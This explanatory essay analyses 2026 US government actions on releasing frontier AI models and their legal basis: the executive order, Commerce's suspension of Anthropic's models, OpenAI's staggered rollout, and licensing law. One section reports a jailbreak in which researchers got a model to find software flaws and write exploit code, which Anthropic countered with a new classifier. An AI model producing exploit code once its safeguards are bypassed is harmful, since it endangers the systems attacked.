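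President Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo cites reports that the top chief executives couldn't attend, and that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would someday become mandatory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign and wanted more oversight.

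On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30 and otherwise changed little. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

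The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If the government examined L5 for 30 days and the partners then had it for another 30, the public would wait 60 days.

The disclaimer about licensing is also narrower than it sounds. The order's section on frontier models gives officials no authority to create a compulsory license, but the order doesn't forbid a license based on some other law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Another clause rules out lawsuits to enforce the order, so Larkfield couldn't use the order to challenge a review that ran past 30 days. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order left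 "covered frontier model" undefined and depended on existing funds.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes the demand for "an application for an individually-validated license" and mentions threats of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for every customer.

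The order therefore came from Commerce under export law, not from the president under the executive order he had signed ten days earlier. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it needs a license for particular exports, without first publishing a rule.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

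Anthropic gave a fuller account after the dispute, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it then tested eight other models on the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce it. If so, the order kept nothing from foreign spies that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but a government laboratory could easily check the claim.

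Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, gave the administration's account at a House hearing in July. Representative Jayapal, who wrote the charter plan, asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. He also said other departments hadn't formally reviewed the letter and didn't need to. S&P Global's report of the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

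It is also unclear whether the government had already approved the release. A Reuters report carried by teiss cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials had tested Fable 5 and agreed to its deployment. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both accounts could be true if they describe different offices, since no law made any one office responsible for approving models. A licensing law would at least have left a dated record of the decision and who made it.

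### How the models came back

On June 26 a second letter let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that the safeguards were now appropriate. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a third letter, dated June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Some accounts say the shutdown lasted 18 days and others 19, depending on whether they count until Commerce lifted the order or until customers regained access.

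Anthropic made concessions to get the government's permission. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

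Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to Noqta, a less established source, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. If that is right, Anthropic received something very like a conditional license, although the letter's legal effect was to remove the need for a license.

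### OpenAI's customer list

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as the second letter. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that officials first had to clear customers. OpenAI described the process to them as sharing names and getting feedback from the government. Neither account makes clear what would have happened if OpenAI had ignored the feedback.

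OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. The company had concluded that Sol was below its own "Critical" level for hacking, so the government asked for more caution than the company's policy required. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

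No order barred OpenAI from releasing Sol to everyone on June 26. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then, and OpenAI's executives could guess what might happen if they refused to cooperate. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

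### A framework that nobody outside can read

On August 4 the White House reviewed the finished framework with AI companies and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. The executive order had classified the testing process but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

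According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models. The government would therefore want to examine L5 if Larkfield offered it as a hosted service, but not if Larkfield published the weights. If the aim is to catch mistakes before they become permanent, publishing the weights is the case that most needs examination, because published weights can't be recalled.

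Officials have a good reason to keep some tests secret, but much less reason to hide which models need testing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades stated the encryption strength or chip speed that triggers a license, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants each review to end in one of a few stated outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and she would let the developer release the model if the government missed its deadline. De Mooy also says that about 100 organizations have approved early access, and nobody has published how officials chose them.

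### Was this a license?

Transformer wrote in June that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only and functionally equivalent to licensing. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, similarly described it in Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

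Only the first question in the table decides whether something was a license. The other three show how fairly it worked.

| Question | June 12 order | GPT-5.6 rollout | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was anything unlawful without permission? | Yes, foreign access to two models | No | No |
| Was there an application? | Yes, for an individual export license | OpenAI sent names and got feedback | A developer can offer its model for review |
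| Was there a criterion? | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published test | None published | A secret threshold |
| Was there an appeal? | Within Commerce, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | None announced | None announced |

The June 12 order was a license in the strict sense, but only for foreign access to two named models. Export rules generally let a company appeal to the bureau's under secretary, but in this case he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior. For American customers, the order worked as a suspension. In the GPT-5.6 rollout, the government made a request backed by a threat. The public had to wait in both cases, but OpenAI received no formal decision it could challenge in court.

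Transformer's claim is therefore too broad. Nobody told other developers that they would break the law by releasing a model without approval, and developers of open models weren't invited to the review. Ball's word "informal" seems about right for what happened to OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. An informal system can be harsher than a licensing law, because a developer can't find out in advance what it has to do.

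The administration can fairly answer that it had to move quickly, because a public rule takes months and a real jailbreak could cause harm within days. The government restored access to the models in under three weeks, after Anthropic had improved a safeguard. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same.

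The critics' case is stronger on motive and consistency. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record that the government submitted to justify those measures as "slim". That case concerns different measures and doesn't prove that the June order was revenge. But if the government had published a test and shown that Fable 5 failed it, it could easily have answered the suspicion.

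### An order about foreigners that stopped everyone

The June 12 order formally applied to the "sale or access" stage. It left Anthropic free to train models and sell them to Americans, but in practice it ended deployment for everyone.

Suppose L5 has 200 million users, 50 million of them foreign, and Larkfield builds a nationality check that wrongly admits one foreigner in 1,000. That would let in 50,000 people. Civil penalties under export law can apply to honest mistakes, and a willful violation can mean up to 20 years in prison. With 90 minutes to decide, Larkfield would shut L5 down too. A license that bars only some users can end up cutting off everyone if the developer can't reliably tell them apart, so a government that wants narrow licenses should make developers build the sorting system first.

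Transformer suspects that officials knew this and used foreign access as a pretext for removing the models altogether. It cites an Axios report that an official wanted the model locked down until the government's own systems were more secure, which supports that reading. The June 26 letter is evidence against it, since the letter restored approved organizations' access to Mythos 5 once the department's concerns about diversion were resolved.

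The order also restricted internal use, which deployment licenses usually don't cover. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An American engineer at Anthropic could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 on the company's code, but a Canadian colleague could not without being a permanent resident. Nationality is a poor guide to who might steal or misuse a model, but officials had managed to restrict a company's internal use of one without a training license.

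The license holder also changed. At first Anthropic needed a license for each foreign user. By June 26 the government was working from a list of approved organizations, which is much closer to licensing customers. OpenAI's list worked similarly, although no order backed it. Neither company's customers could apply to the government themselves, so a small hospital that wanted Mythos 5 depended on Anthropic to submit its name.

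### What export and emergency laws allow

Export law is strongest when something leaves the country. If Larkfield sent L5's weights to a laboratory in Beijing, it would probably be exporting technology, and the Commerce Department could require a license. Fable 5's customers typed requests and got answers back, but never received the weights.

The bureau had long treated that kind of access as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau added in a 2016 rule that technology isn't released merely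 because someone could access it.

The government's best reply is that distillation can copy a model's abilities from its answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing to its models. If enough answers can reproduce the model, selling answers starts to look like selling the technology. The Harvard essay disputes this by comparing it to a similar case under existing export rules. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program isn't a "deemed export", even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

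The order's second weakness was that it covered every foreign national in the world, while one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign spies had some factual basis but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The other provision fits better, since it lets the department put temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but it still controls only exports. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think the bureau lacks that power now.

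The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which lets the government argue that there is nothing left to decide. Members of Congress had also questioned the order's legal basis in a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

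Emergency laws wouldn't have worked much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop companies from selling some cloud services to Russia. But the act protects "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may qualify. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs, so a judge would hesitate to read it as authorizing AI licenses, which it doesn't mention. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from industry and require companies to fill government orders first, but it doesn't expressly authorize the president to approve AI models.

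None of these laws clearly covers Larkfield if it trains L5 in Ohio with American staff and sells it only to Americans. The government is therefore most likely to lack statutory authority for licensing training or domestic deployment, and very unlikely to lack it for licensing chip exports. That is why the Institute for Law and AI concluded that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

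### Free speech and prior restraint

Congress could grant the missing authority, but it would have to comply with the Constitution. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, which is an official ban on speech before it occurs. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that national security was at stake.

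Courts haven't settled how far a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Another court could easily disagree. Users may also have their own right to receive information.

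This objection is weakest against a training license. Running 20,000 chips for months looks more like operating a factory than publishing a book, and the authority would mostly be checking locks and shutdown plans. The objection is strongest against a license to release weights, particularly if permission depends on what the model will say. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. A court would probably strike down such a condition quickly if anyone found out about it. Refusing a license because L5 gives working instructions for a pathogen would also be a decision based on content, but the government would have a far stronger reason for it.

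In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, and that the censor, not the filmmaker, must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. If judges treated L5's release the same way, Congress couldn't simply require Larkfield to prove that L5 is safe. Many supporters of licensing consider that requirement its main advantage. Anthropic's draft would survive a court challenge much more easily, because it requires the government to persuade a judge first.

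The rule is looser when a permit doesn't depend on content. In 2002 the Court upheld Chicago's permits for large events in its parks without requiring the city to go to court over each refusal, though it still expected clear standards and a chance of judicial review. A deployment license that tested whether L5 can escape from a server would have a good chance of falling under this looser rule. A license with a secret threshold would be hard to defend under either case.

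### How much Congress can hand over

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, it upheld a fund that pays for telephone and internet service, although critics said Congress had given the agency too much freedom to set the charge that finances the fund.

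A license based on 10^26 operations and a list of dangerous abilities should therefore survive a challenge under the doctrine. The doctrine is a greater threat to a broad development license or company charter if the law lets officials refuse anyone they consider "unsafe" and doesn't define the word. Such a law might survive, but several justices would like a stricter rule, and its sponsors could avoid the risk by adding a page of criteria.

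The related "major questions" doctrine is a greater legal threat to what the government did in June. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Stretching an export law to control the release of frontier models is close to a textbook example of claiming such a power without that permission, though some judges give the executive more room on national security. A licensing statute would remove most of this problem by giving clear permission.

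Licensed auditors raise a different question, because Congress can't give private companies unchecked power over their competitors or clients. In the 2025 case, the Court accepted a private body that advised the agency and remained subordinate to it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers seem to satisfy this limit, since they would report to the government and couldn't block L5 themselves. The self-regulatory organization described in Lawfare would satisfy it only if officials could overrule the organization, and the proposal lets them do so.

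Under Jayapal's plan, Congress would approve the largest AI companies by granting them charters. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president, who can veto it. If that applies to the charters, the president could veto any of them, which may not be what Jayapal intends.

### Notice and a hearing

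The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. This protection matters most for suspensions and revocations. Larkfield would have a weak claim to a first license that the authority had discretion to refuse. It would have a stronger claim once L5 was lawfully on sale or Larkfield held a charter, because the government would then be taking away a valuable right it already had.

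The duty applies even in national security cases. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval base in Oregon. The court said the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic says it received the evidence against Fable 5 only verbally. Foreign customers cut off by the order had even less opportunity to object.

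Officials can act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. The FRONTIER Act would work this way, although its provisional orders would last 45 days, a long time for a company to lose its best model. Customers also need some protection under an access license, since a security firm dropped from an approved list could lose its business without ever seeing the accusation against it.

### The position in December 2026

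The administration's most public step since the summer has also been voluntary. On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what they call "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't require anyone to get permission, and no court can enforce it.

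The November elections may matter more. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress starts in January 2027 will lapse, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced.

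They would then need the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill with rules on data centers' power costs. That shows how widely voters' anger about electricity prices has spread, but it is little evidence that two-thirds of senators would vote to license AI models.

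The proposals that require permission before development are the least likely to become law. They include the Sanders bill and a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Trump would almost certainly veto either, and he would almost certainly veto Jayapal's charters too if her framework became a bill.

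The FRONTIER Act has a better chance. A Republican leads it, 11 members from both parties have co-sponsored it, and it would override some state laws, which Trump has wanted to curb since at least last December. It would also give the Commerce Department a lawful way to do roughly what it did in June. But it would stop the president from using other powers against an imminent catastrophic risk, and he may prefer the freedom he has now. Overriding state laws will also be unpopular with many Democrats, including Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws.

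Narrower bills could pass separately or as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants a government-led process for testing models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A president who opposes regulation could sign either without appearing to create a licensing agency, since companies could still release models without asking permission first.

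Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may tighten limits on AI chip exports before the session ends. That would extend the one part of AI licensing that already has a firm legal basis. From January, Democratic committee chairs can also demand the secret framework and the list of trusted partners, and call Kessler back to explain what the June evaluation found. They don't need the president's signature for that, though he could resist their subpoenas in court.
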